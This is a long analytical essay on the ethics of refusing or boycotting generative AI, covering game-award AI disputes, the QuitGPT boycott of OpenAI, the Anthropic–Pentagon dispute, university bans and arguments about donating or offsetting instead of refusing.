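Press reports differ over whether any generated art reached players, but the studio's statements make it fairly clear that some did, by mistake. In *Clair Obscur having its Indie Game Game Of The Year award stripped*, the forum user skibidithink quotes a clarification that Sandfall gave to the newspaper *El País*. Sandfall said that some of the team briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures, the images that cover surfaces in a game. The studio missed some of these in its final checks and replaced them within five days of release. The game's director, Guillaume Broche, later said that humans made everything in it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur*. He said the team hadn't liked AI when they tried it, and that "it felt wrong".

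Sandfall drew a line by domain. Windows Central's *The Indie Game Awards disqualifies Expedition 33 for AI usage* quotes the studio as answering "no" to AI for anything creative. It is debatable whether a few temporary textures crossed that line, since nobody meant players to see them. But the organisers' rule was about how a studio develops a game, so it applied whether or not the textures reached players. The organisers also had a complaint about honesty. Even someone who thinks the rule is silly can agree that a studio shouldn't give a false assurance to get into a competition, although Sandfall may have forgotten a brief experiment from three years earlier.

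The organisers' written statement refers to "gen AI art in production", so the case didn't test what they would do about code, though their rule makes no exception for it. Windows Central objects that such strict rules encourage studios to keep quiet about minor uses, and that Photoshop has long had automatic features that nobody minds. The worry about silence is reasonable, because organisers can rarely check what a studio did. The comparison with Photoshop is weaker, since organisers could list the tools their rules cover.

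The argument over code intensified in November 2026. *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game'* (Plunkett, 2026) reports a statement by 19 jurors of another competition, the Independent Games Festival (IGF). They believe that generative AI damages the environment, people's livelihoods, users' minds, the quality of public information and the power of creative workers, and that these harms "do not depend on what is generated". They say code is no exception because programming is also creative work and companies trained their models on programmers' past work without consent.

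*Big Walk*, a game by the Australian studio House House, brought this issue into focus. The game slowed down briefly at sunrise and sunset, and the developers used a chatbot to help find a fix after running out of other ideas. *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) puts the fix at about ten lines of code. The studio said that AI had played a part in less than 0.1% of the game's code (LeBlanc, 2026, *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code*).

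The jurors are right that the upstream objections apply to code too, and their point about respect for programmers is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks only art is creative. But some of the harms do depend on what people generate. A fake news photograph can mislead thousands of people, while ten lines of code that keep a game running smoothly at sunset mislead nobody. The jurors could still refuse to vote for the game because of the harms that are the same whatever people generate, but that is the general refuser's argument, and people who draw the line by domain already have an answer to it.

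The 19 signatories speak only for themselves, and the festival has not banned anything. In *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure*, Wen (2026) finds wide opposition in the industry to generated art but much less agreement about code. Osama Dorias, one of the jurors, stands by the pledge but thinks critics treated House House unfairly, because other studios had also told the festival about AI use that they didn't disclose on Steam. Robin Ward, a developer, respects the strict view even though it would count against a game he worked on. Artists redrew all the pictures for its commercial release, but they used the earlier Midjourney versions as a reference.

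Audiences seem to draw distinctions too. Most of the public anger that Wen describes is about pictures and sound. Outside games, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that most Americans would accept some role for AI in forecasting the weather and developing medicines, but not in matchmaking or religious advice. These questions were about AI in general, so they don't show where people would draw the line on chatbots. It is also unclear how many people with moral objections to AI object to every use. Gallup's finding about ethically opposed employees, for example, concerned people who don't use AI at work, and some of them may use it at home.

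This reason is less stable than the others because expectations can change. *Slotbound*, a game that one person made with generative AI, took in more than $1 million in its first week on Steam, so plenty of buyers either don't mind or don't check. If audiences stopped assuming that people draw the pictures in games, generated pictures would no longer deceive them, but the pictures could still put illustrators out of work. For now, developers who avoid AI can display a "No Gen AI" seal designed by the studio Polygon Treehouse, so buyers who care can find their games without everyone else having to agree.

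### The cost of refusing

Domains may differ most clearly in what people give up by refusing AI. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI reports that it published a study in *Science* in October 2026 comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system got 83% right and the doctors, who could consult reference materials, got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

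That is 47 more correct diagnoses per 100 very hard cases, and 33 more per 100 emergency cases. Results from simulations may not hold for real patients, and a correct diagnosis only helps if there is a treatment. A good result for a specialised system also does not show that an ordinary chatbot would be adequate. Still, even a far smaller benefit in practice could be much larger than that of a birthday poem. A hospital that refused such a system on principle would need to justify its refusal to the patients whose illnesses its doctors missed.

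By comparison, when a magazine refuses to use AI to generate its covers, readers lose nothing and may prefer the result. Only the publisher bears a significant cost, because it has to pay an illustrator, and much of that money becomes the illustrator's income.

Programming falls somewhere in between. One independent developer told Wen that adding a feature at a large studio had meant writing specifications, persuading engineers and waiting weeks, but that AI now lets them try an idea in an afternoon. The game workers' branch of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain argues that working with AI is less fulfilling and teaches people less. Both may be right about different people. An employee required to use AI loses a part of the job they enjoyed, while someone working alone on a small budget may finish a game that would otherwise never exist.

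How much is lost by refusing AI also depends on what else is available. House House turned to a chatbot after its other attempts to fix a brief slowdown at sunset had failed, so refusing would have meant leaving the fault in the game. That is a real but small loss, and some jurors understandably thought the slowdown was worth tolerating. The case for using AI can also be weak in medicine. If a doctor can recognise a common rash at a glance, the patient gains little from a machine's second opinion.

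Costs like these give people a reason to accept AI in one place and refuse it in another, but they give AI companies little reason to behave better. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system and a magazine that turns down an image generator may be dealing with the same supplier. If the hospital keeps paying however the supplier behaves, the supplier can lose the magazine's business without changing how it treats authors or data workers.

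## The case for boycotting companies instead of domains

Suppose the hospital and the magazine both dropped that supplier and bought whatever AI they still wanted from a better-behaved one. The first supplier would then lose money because of its bad behavior. People who boycott AI companies hope for something like this, and they needn't care whether a chatbot is writing code, poems or diagnoses.

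A company boycott suits some objections better than others. The large AI companies all trained their models on other people's work, so a novelist who objects to that gains little by moving from one to another. Anthropic, which gained users from the biggest AI boycott so far, settled with authors over pirated books. If you object instead to a donation by one company's president, you have a reason to leave that company but not to give up AI.

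### The QuitGPT campaign

The QuitGPT boycott asks people to give up ChatGPT. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to a loose coalition of activists, who started it when public records revealed that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had donated to MAGA Inc. MAGA Inc is a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that supports Donald Trump. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) puts the donation at $25 million, the largest MAGA Inc received in 2025. Brockman gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against AI regulation.

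The organisers told their story in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They began by mentioning the donation to friends, who said they would just switch. Then their first Instagram post got 20 million views. They complain that a company founded to benefit humanity is now "funding MAGA", but it was Brockman and his wife who gave the money. A subscriber's $20 a month goes to OpenAI and reaches a politician only through whatever Brockman earns there.

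The government contracts are a more direct grievance. Employees of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, have used a tool powered by ChatGPT to screen job applicants. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down because the government wouldn't accept limits on how it used Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on its classified network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it contained "technical safeguards" against abuse, but many people doubted this.

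An early version of QuitGPT's page had a longer list of complaints, including emotional dependence on chatbots, advertising, and lobbying for the fast, unregulated expansion of data centres. Most of these would also apply to other AI companies. The campaign's demands are narrower. The organisers told Psst that they would stop only when OpenAI's executives had committed to ending all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and the company had refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They also said they were not against AI.

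### A weak target that is easy to leave

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman gave the campaign its main strategic argument in March 2026, in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He thinks the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, targeted the city's buses rather than trying to end all segregation at once. Bregman believes campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because they asked too much. Leaving Facebook meant losing family photos and community groups, whereas anyone can cancel ChatGPT in ten seconds and find a rival that is just as good.

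Bregman also thinks OpenAI is unusually vulnerable. It was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026, it had started running advertisements, and investors were watching its subscriber numbers. He says people who don't pay should also delete the app, because their conversations still help the company. He wants everyone to then try an alternative and tell at least one person why. He uses AI tools in his own work every day.

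It would be odd to demand that campaigners take on every offender or none, though choosing OpenAI as a target because it is weak may seem unfair if other companies behave as badly.

 
A tenants' group can reasonably picket the landlord most likely to give in, provided that this landlord has done something wrong.

A bigger problem is QuitGPT's hope, stated in its FAQ, that "We can push OpenAI over the edge". A company that expects ruin whatever it does has no reason to meet anyone's demands, and one that is losing its ordinary customers may want military contracts more. The organisers' promise to stop once OpenAI changes is important because it gives the company something to gain.

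An easy boycott has drawbacks too, since people who can leave in ten seconds can return just as quickly. Leaving takes longer for anyone who follows analysts' advice, reported by FOX 4, to save old conversations first. Still, an easy boycott can recruit people who would never join a demanding one. Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied campaign, lists a range of technology subscriptions to cancel, but recommends QuitGPT to anyone who is a "one-action kind of person".

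### How many people joined

The campaign's own count rose quickly, from 700,000 people in mid-February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, to 1.5 million by 1 March, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). It claimed 2.5 million within days of the Pentagon deal and 4 million by June, and the organisers gave Psst a figure of 4.5 million.

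These figures include more than cancelled subscriptions. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million also included people who had only promised to give up the app or had posted about the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that in June the campaign said it worked from "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data". Someone who signed on the website and also shared posts might be counted more than once, and some of the people who shared posts might never have used ChatGPT.

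Some reports did not distinguish between joining the campaign and leaving ChatGPT. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* wrote that over 2.5 million users had already left. Psst's introduction to an interview with the organisers credits the campaign with mobilising over four million people to cancel their subscriptions, but in the interview the organisers estimate that they directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. That is fewer than one in twenty of the people they count as having joined. Psst did not verify either figure.

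If each of those 200,000 people had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year in revenue, roughly a third of one per cent of the $14 billion loss it already expected. The organisers claim a much larger effect, a $1.5 billion fall in the company's market value. That works out at $7,500 per cancellation, or 31 years of payments. Investors may well value a subscriber at more than one year's fees, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares that spring, so nobody could check the claimed fall against a share price.

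### What happened to ChatGPT

People reacted to the Pentagon deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from Sensor Tower, an app-tracking firm, showing that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and that one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart that day, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

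Usage changed much less than deletions did. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, though some of that drop may have been a weekend effect. They ended up 2% below the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

Futurism reports that deletions of the ChatGPT app were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and still 132% higher in April. Comparisons with the previous year overstate the reaction, since more people now had the app to delete. The organisers give a higher figure than any of these, an increase of almost 600% right after the deal.

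By December, the company's growth had offset any loss. In late February, Search Engine Land reported more than 900 million weekly users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest numbers. All these numbers come from OpenAI.

| | Late February 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Over 900 million | About 1.2 billion |
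| Paying consumers | Over 50 million | Not given separately |
| Paying business users | Over 9 million | Not given separately |
| All paying users | Over 59 million | Over 100 million |

Headlines that compared 100 million with February's 50 million overstated the growth because the February figure left out businesses, as Kowalski (2026) also points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*. With businesses included, the number of paying users rose by about 70%. On average, OpenAI took less than two days to gain 200,000 of them. It might have grown even faster without the boycott, but an effect of the size the organisers estimate would be too small to see in these totals.

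The boycott doesn't explain all of OpenAI's troubles either. Bregman cites a fall in ChatGPT's market share from 69% to 45%, which Fortune (2026) dates to the year ending in January 2026, before the boycott had got going. Google's Gemini gained much of that share. OpenAI also reached a billion weekly users seven months later than planned, but PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes the difficulty to competition and to users' dislike of the GPT-5 model, which slowed growth in autumn 2025.

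Claude's rise had other causes. It was 124th in Apple's US chart on 28 January and had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February, before the Pentagon deal. Anthropic had also released a feature for importing a chatbot's memory of its user, which made switching easier. Many people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend were probably reacting to the news without having heard of QuitGPT, although its organisers say they helped publicise the deal.

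Altman later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy", and the organisers say he admitted to staff that he had handled it badly. They credit pressure from employees as well as the public. But regretting how he made the deal didn't mean giving it up, and the organisers were still pressing their demands when they spoke to Psst. They have since adopted a method that doesn't depend on customers. In QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, they and more than 50 other groups ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future.

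### Whether Claude was a better choice

Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When it held to this condition, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in September 2026, although another federal court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. The refusal therefore hurt Anthropic, even if it also brought in new customers.

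But Anthropic had not refused military work in general. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the Saturday Claude reached the top of the app chart. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, reports that Maven, a military system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

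Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). If a human does decide, this use is compatible with the limits Anthropic had asked for. It may still horrify someone who cancelled ChatGPT to keep their money away from war.

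What a boycotter should conclude depends on their original objection. Someone who left because of Brockman's donation has learned nothing new about it and can still defend the switch. So can someone who left because OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic rejected. A person who objects to any use of AI in choosing targets can't defend paying for Claude on these facts. A person who objects to Palantir probably can't either, because QuitGPT names one of Palantir's founders as a backer of Leading the Future.

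People who switched that weekend can fairly say they didn't know about Maven. Bowman holds that we are obliged to act only on information we can reasonably be expected to have, and few subscribers could have known which models a classified system was running. That excuse no longer held by the summer, at least for anyone who follows the news closely enough to join a boycott.

A boycotter could also argue that the company they switch to only has to be better than the one they left, not blameless. If customers treat a company that refuses two military uses just like a company that refuses none, neither gains by refusing anything. I think this is right, but it works only if customers keep checking which uses each company refuses.

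 A company that has already won their loyalty has less reason to stay better than its rivals.

### Refusing to pay the industry

Bowman objects to the whole industry, so moving a subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic would not answer the objection. Bowman treats generative models as a technology and "AI" as a brand that companies use to make that technology seem more capable than it is. The companies do the harm, and it does not stop when one person stops using a model. They build data centres where water is already scarce, push generated answers into web search and customer service, and replace skilled workers with machines that do the job less well.

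Bowman concludes that using a model is wrong only if that use does harm, but that everyone has a duty to deny the industry power. On this view, it may be acceptable to use a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet but wrong to write an admiring article about it, because the article helps give the industry power. A university that adopts the tools widely also gives the industry power over its teaching.

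Bowman doubts that customers' money matters much, and claims that the AI industry would have just as much power if every human on earth boycotted it. Bowman still largely refuses to pay for AI, and avoids products that adopt it, on the grounds that refusing starts conversations and changes minds, which Bowman expects to matter more than withholding a few dollars a month. If so, a refusal does very little unless other people hear about it.

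Bowman also tries to restrict the use of generative models at the University of British Columbia, gives talks about their limits, and uses technical countermeasures against companies that collect data from websites. Bowman's own laboratory allows the models, but users must be able to explain and stand by every line they produce.

Bowman uses some companies' premium models at no personal cost and counts it as a small bonus that this costs the companies money. But if usage figures help attract investment, as Bowman later accepted, a free user may still be helping the industry. A university may also be paying for access that its professors get free. QuitGPT's organisers mention a petition at the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year.

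Models that run on a user's own computer avoid both difficulties, and would also suit a boycotter who can't find an acceptable company to switch to. Bowman has no qualms about such models, but in March 2026 described the ones already tried as little more than toys.

### The debate among effective altruists

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, debated whether to pay for ChatGPT long before QuitGPT. Many of them fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. When OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription, one of them listed arguments for and against subscribing without taking a side.

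The most direct reason against subscribing was that the money would help a leading AI company build more dangerous systems. Another was that people who warn about AI might be more credible and persuasive if they gave something up themselves. Animal rights activists are usually vegetarian or vegan, and some climate activists don't fly. Not subscribing also gives you a chance to explain your reasons when a friend asks why you haven't signed up.

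On the other side, one subscription makes little or no difference, and a public boycott might distract from lobbying and safety research. People who want to warn others about AI also need to know what it can do. One participant thought a boycott would be mainly symbolic and would work only if people gave up all such models, losing useful tools for making their case. Another asked whether anyone was planning to boycott Windows, since they expected the large revenues to come from Microsoft building the technology into its products.

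The same participant wanted to reward OpenAI for taking safety more seriously than one would expect of a large company. Three years later, effective altruists were discussing whether to boycott it. This is a problem for anyone who chooses between companies by their conduct, because they can keep paying for a monthly subscription after the company's good reputation is out of date.

Bregman's campaign reopened the debate in early 2026. One supporter suggested that even a 5% chance of reforming or damaging OpenAI might justify some effort, since joining requires so little. This argument depends on whether 5% is roughly right, and on whether damaging OpenAI would do good if its customers moved to another company building equally powerful systems. For people whose main fear is catastrophe, the second question matters more than Brockman's donation.

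Others were more practical. One asked whether giving up a free account would hurt OpenAI or save it money, and noticed that only one box on QuitGPT's form was for people who had cancelled a subscription. Another pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the US government use its systems for missile and cyber defence, but thought much better of the company after it refused the Pentagon's terms.

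There were also conflicts of interest. The supporter who raised the 5% chance disclosed that their health organisation used OpenAI's models and had received free credits from the company. They also said that a major funder of effective altruism had ties to Anthropic and so could hardly back the boycott.

The earlier debate also included an argument for paying. If a subscription makes you more productive, you could earn more and give the extra money to groups that work on AI safety. Giving $20 a month would match what you paid OpenAI, and someone whose work went much faster might give several times that. Whether this does more good than cancelling depends on people actually donating, and those who intend to may not follow through.

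## The case for using AI and acting on its harms in other ways

One view is that people who worry about AI should keep using it where it helps them and tackle its harms in other ways. Someone might subscribe to a chatbot, for example, and donate to people who work on its dangers. People who hold this view may think the harms are serious, but they think refusing to use AI does little about them and that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

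### What one university's ban would achieve

De Fine Licht defends this view for universities. He had argued in 2024 that universities are sometimes right to ban students from using generative AI, and in 2025 he went back over that case and found it much weaker. He sets aside whether students do wrong by using chatbots, and asks only whether a single university does wrong by letting them. The argument he tests runs:

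1. The university has a strong moral reason to restrict students' use of generative AI heavily.
2. If it has a strong moral reason to do this, it has a strong pro tanto reason to do it.
3. So it has a strong pro tanto reason to restrict that use heavily.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, and he considers two ways to support it. He could argue that the restriction would reduce some harm (a difference-making argument), or that allowing the use is a way of taking part in wrongdoing, whatever its effects (a non-difference-making argument).

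He rejects the difference-making arguments, including the one about electricity. Companies train large models for everybody, so one university's ban would not cancel a training run. Students' questions use some power too, but he thinks their effect on the climate is practically zero, even if you count small risks of harm as well as certain harms. A ban would not change data work either, since the companies would go on hiring people on the same terms. He makes a partial exception for water, because students' questions might affect how much a data centre draws. But a ban would save water only if students obeyed it, and some would keep using AI in secret.

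Some of his figures do little to support his argument. He says training GPT-4 used as much electricity as 2,000 American households use in a year, and compares that with the country's 145 million homes, but almost any single project looks small beside a whole country. He also cites an estimate that AI emits 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than a person producing the same text or pictures. That would be a saving only if the person stopped emitting carbon when AI took over the job, and people still heat their homes when they have less work.

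One university's leniency might also encourage others to be lenient. De Fine Licht replies that this could be true of Harvard or MIT but hardly of a less famous university, and that any university can teach its students to be critical of AI. Even on this view, Harvard would have a reason for caution that less famous universities lack.

A ban can also do harm. In *Should Universities Restrict Generative AI?*, a shorter piece for a general audience, de Fine Licht warns that the students with the least time, money and academic support may depend most on chatbots. If the university bans chatbots, these students may use whatever they can get, without guidance and with worse privacy protection. He would rather the university bought licences for tools it had checked.

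The arguments that don't depend on whether refusing AI makes a difference appeal to a principle of complicity, which the philosopher Christopher Kutz defends. De Fine Licht answers that exploitation isn't built into AI, since companies could behave better. That is true, but a university buys from a company as it is now, and the fact that the company could behave better doesn't excuse what it does.

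His better answer is that a university can use AI without simply going along with how companies make it. It can demand better conditions for data workers, choose efficient suppliers, and tell students what it is doing. He admits that many universities probably fall short of this. So his defence covers a university only if it really presses its suppliers, rather than just signing the cheapest contract and publishing a page of guidelines.

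### Whether the same standard would forbid computers

De Fine Licht's best-known kind of objection is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. Mining the metals in computers and servers damages the environment and often exploits workers. If harms like these give a university a strong reason to ban chatbots, they also give it a strong reason to ban computers, without which it could hardly teach, do research or pay its staff.

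But the numbered argument establishes only a pro tanto reason, and it isn't absurd to have one against buying computers if the need to run a university outweighs it. To get the absurd result, de Fine Licht has to add that a university with such a reason "needs to act on it through heavily restrictive measures", which is not part of premise 2. The *reductio* therefore works against people who think any serious taint settles the matter, and most critics of AI can avoid it by claiming less.

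Computers are also harder to give up than AI. Universities taught without chatbots until late 2022, and many courses could do so again next term. This difference will shrink if laboratories and employers come to rely on AI as heavily as on computers. De Fine Licht already thinks a ban could put students at a disadvantage, so a university might have strong reasons both for and against a ban.

Somebody who took the taint of computers seriously could still use them, but keep each laptop for six years instead of four and buy reconditioned ones. The equivalent for chatbots is to use them sparingly, which is close to what de Fine Licht recommends.

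De Fine Licht also grants that universities could press AI companies if they acted together, because they are customers and train the people these companies want to hire. Yet in the shorter piece he doubts that even a ban by every university would change the development of AI. Both claims can be true, since it is easier to get a company to raise pay for data workers than to stop it building models. But universities have little bargaining power if they will never give up a company's product, so those that hope to influence a supplier may need to be willing to refuse what it sells.

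On the blog Pluralistic, the novelist Cory Doctorow makes a more combative version of the argument from computers. He runs a language model on his laptop every day to catch typing errors. It finds three or four in each post, though about half of the errors it reports aren't real. To readers who think language models are tainted by their origins, he answers that the silicon chips in their own devices go back to William Shockley, a racist, and he calls their attitude "purity culture". He thinks the better response to a technology with bad makers is to take it from them and release free versions.

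The comparison with Shockley misses what most refusers object to. Shockley's opinions were repugnant, but buying a chip today doesn't pay Shockley or continue anything Shockley did. Data workers and authors are alive, and their complaints are about how companies treat them. Doctorow's more specific arguments are stronger. In Pluralistic's *Discernment*, Doctorow says that the laptop model uses no more energy than blurring a picture in an image editor, and has network logs to show that it sends no data to anyone. The remaining objection is to the copying of published work, which Doctorow defends on the grounds that search engines and the *Oxford English Dictionary* also depend on it. An author might answer that a language model, unlike a dictionary, can write novels.

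Doctorow thinks people should work against the AI companies' campaign to impoverish creative workers. *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (2026), a review of Doctorow's book on life after AI, quotes the book's advice to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". An illustrator could follow this advice by joining a union that bargains over AI, and still use a chatbot to draft the union's minutes.

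### Shopping with a bad map

The philosopher Ewan Kingston starts from a different problem, which is how little shoppers know. A phone may contain gold that armed men took from a Congolese miner. Kingston calls practices like this grave flaws, and distinguishes three ways of shopping when they may lie behind a product:

- *Conscientious consumption* means following personal rules about which products to buy or avoid, according to their apparent links to grave flaws.
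- *Cavalier consumption* means buying without regard to those links.
- *Relinquishment* means buying in the same way as a cavalier consumer, but giving the time and money this saves to remedying the flaws.

Kingston argues that ordinary consumers usually have at least as much moral reason to practise relinquishment as to shop conscientiously. He imagines someone leading a team across a minefield. Headquarters regularly sends the leader maps, but they show some mines that don't exist and omit some that do. The leader could keep using the maps and try to improve them. They could also ignore the maps, avoid the area altogether, or leave clearing the mines to a better-equipped team coming behind, and leave that team some extra rations. As the maps get worse, following them does less good, but reading them takes just as long. At some point the leader does better to put the maps away and help the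 other team.

Kingston thinks shoppers are also poorly informed about what they buy. The iPhone 6 contained parts from 785 suppliers in 31 countries. Organisations that certify products compete for companies' business and can't inspect everything. Even when shoppers know where a product came from, they can misjudge what avoiding it will do. Some analysts think campaigns against footballs stitched by children and minerals from war zones made things worse. Ethical products also often cost more. Fairphone's handset, made with minerals from sources the company has checked, cost about twice as much as a comparable phone.

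Kingston argues that avoiding global supply chains altogether, as the leader might avoid the minefield, risks harming many of the world's poorest people, who have come to depend on this trade. He also considers whether ignorance would undermine relinquishment, since donors may not know which causes are effective. He answers that a donor can study one problem in depth, whereas a shopper has to keep track of every product they buy.

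Suppose two AI companies each charge $20 a month and you want to pay the better-behaved one. You spend five hours comparing them, then an hour every two months checking that nothing has changed, which makes 11 hours in the first year. If an hour of your time is worth $25, the research takes $275 worth of your time.

Let *p* be the probability that your research picks out the better company, and *s* what you spend in a year. On average, the better company gets *ps* and the worse one gets (1 − *p*)*s*, a difference of (2*p* − 1)*s*. If *s* is $240 and *p* is 0.6, the difference is $48. If you tossed a coin instead, it would average zero. So your 11 hours of research give the better company an average lead of $48, when you could have given $275 to a group that represents data workers. That sum is about a month's pay for many of the Kenyan workers whom Wilson and colleagues surveyed.

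A dollar of spending and a dollar of donations don't do the same amount of good, so the sums don't settle the question, but they show that the answer depends partly on how long the research takes. If you can learn what you need from one reliable article in 20 minutes, the research takes about $8 worth of time, and choosing carefully looks sensible. Kingston allows for easy cases like this. Time also can't always be turned into money. A salaried teacher can't sell a free evening, though they could spend it volunteering.

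The argument has a bigger gap as a case against refusing AI, because relinquishment is an alternative to careful shopping rather than to refusal. Someone who gives up chatbots doesn't need to compare them, so they save the 11 hours and the $240 subscription, and could donate the value of both. Relinquishment is better than refusal only if the chatbot is worth having, which returns us to the question of what people lose by going without.

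### How much users of AI can find out

A person who uses AI may deal with only two or three companies, whereas buying phones, shirts and chocolate involves hundreds of supply chains. Much of what AI companies do wrong also happens at their own headquarters. Kingston says his argument is weaker in such cases, and people can learn that a company downloaded pirated books or that its president donated to a politician without being experts on supply chains.

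Other information about AI companies is hard to find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of training its models in the 2024 index but not in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

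IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. These scores could help someone who only wants to reward openness, but they are a poor guide to conduct, because a more open company doesn't necessarily pay people better.

AI users therefore know more than phone buyers about some wrongs and perhaps just as little about others. For someone who wants to choose a chatbot by its energy use or its maker's treatment of data workers, Kingston's argument is a good reason to donate instead. It is much less help to someone deciding whether to leave a company over a widely reported military contract. It also hardly applies to refusals based on downstream harm, since a magazine editor, for example, knows whether a generated cover will replace a commission.

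### When a payment cancels a harm

Offsetting, unlike relinquishment, requires the donation to match the harm, because it is meant to cancel that harm. De Fine Licht suggests that universities could offset the carbon from their use of AI by paying for forests or renewable energy. Philosophers have argued for years about whether offsetting works.

The argument for offsetting is that if you emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and pay for the removal of another tonne, the atmosphere ends up as it would have been, and nobody is worse off. Dan Baras rejects this argument in *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), holding that emitting and offsetting never has quite the same result as not emitting, and that the result isn't all that matters. Baras still thinks people should offset the emissions they cause.

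Offsetting may change who bears the risk, because the tonne of carbon you emit and the tonne you remove may affect the weather in different places. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, defends offsetting against this worry. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, summarises Elson's view as the claim that shifting harms from some people to others is no injustice if the total doesn't rise, and replies that an offset often comes later than the emissions and that the delay can add to the risk.

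How the offset works may also matter. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity distinguish sequestering, which removes your own carbon from the air, from forestalling, which stops somebody else from emitting. They think sequestering can often make an emission permissible and forestalling usually can't, although *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* gives reasons to doubt that permissibility divides this way. If you spill paint on a neighbour's drive, it is better to clean it up than to stop another neighbour from spilling some.

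Offsetting suits the harm from AI's electricity use better than its other harms, because a tonne of carbon does much the same damage whoever emits it. The amount to offset varies enormously with use. Willison (2026) reports Simon Couch's estimate that his heavy use of a coding assistant is equivalent to 4,400 typical chatbot queries a day. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would take more than 14 months to ask that many. A standard offset for every subscriber would therefore charge light users far too much or heavy users far too little.

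Michael Dickens tries something much harder in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, which asks what a subscriber should give to AI safety groups to cancel the added risk of catastrophe. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much a dollar of revenue adds to an AI company's value. A typical guess is $7.
2. Estimate how much more the company can then raise and spend, at 5% to 20% of the added value.
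3. Divide by what the leading companies spend in a year, which Dickens put at $66 billion for 2026.
4. Multiply by the cost of cancelling all the harm from that spending, which Dickens guesses at 10 to 100 times the $30 million to $100 million that now goes to AI safety each year.

With 10% in the second step and $5 billion in the fourth, the donation comes to about five cents per dollar of subscription. Dickens uses ranges instead of single figures and gets a median of six cents but an average of 87, because there is a small chance that the harm is very large. On that average, a $20 subscription calls for a donation of about $17 a month. Dickens admits having "no clue" what the fourth step should be, and decided to give a dollar for every dollar spent on Claude. That is generous, but with inputs this uncertain nobody could know that it had cancelled any harm. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT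 Plus subscriptions* gives a reason for offsetting that doesn't depend on exact sums. Someone who offsets publicly shows others that they care, much as a vegetarian does, and this may help people act together.

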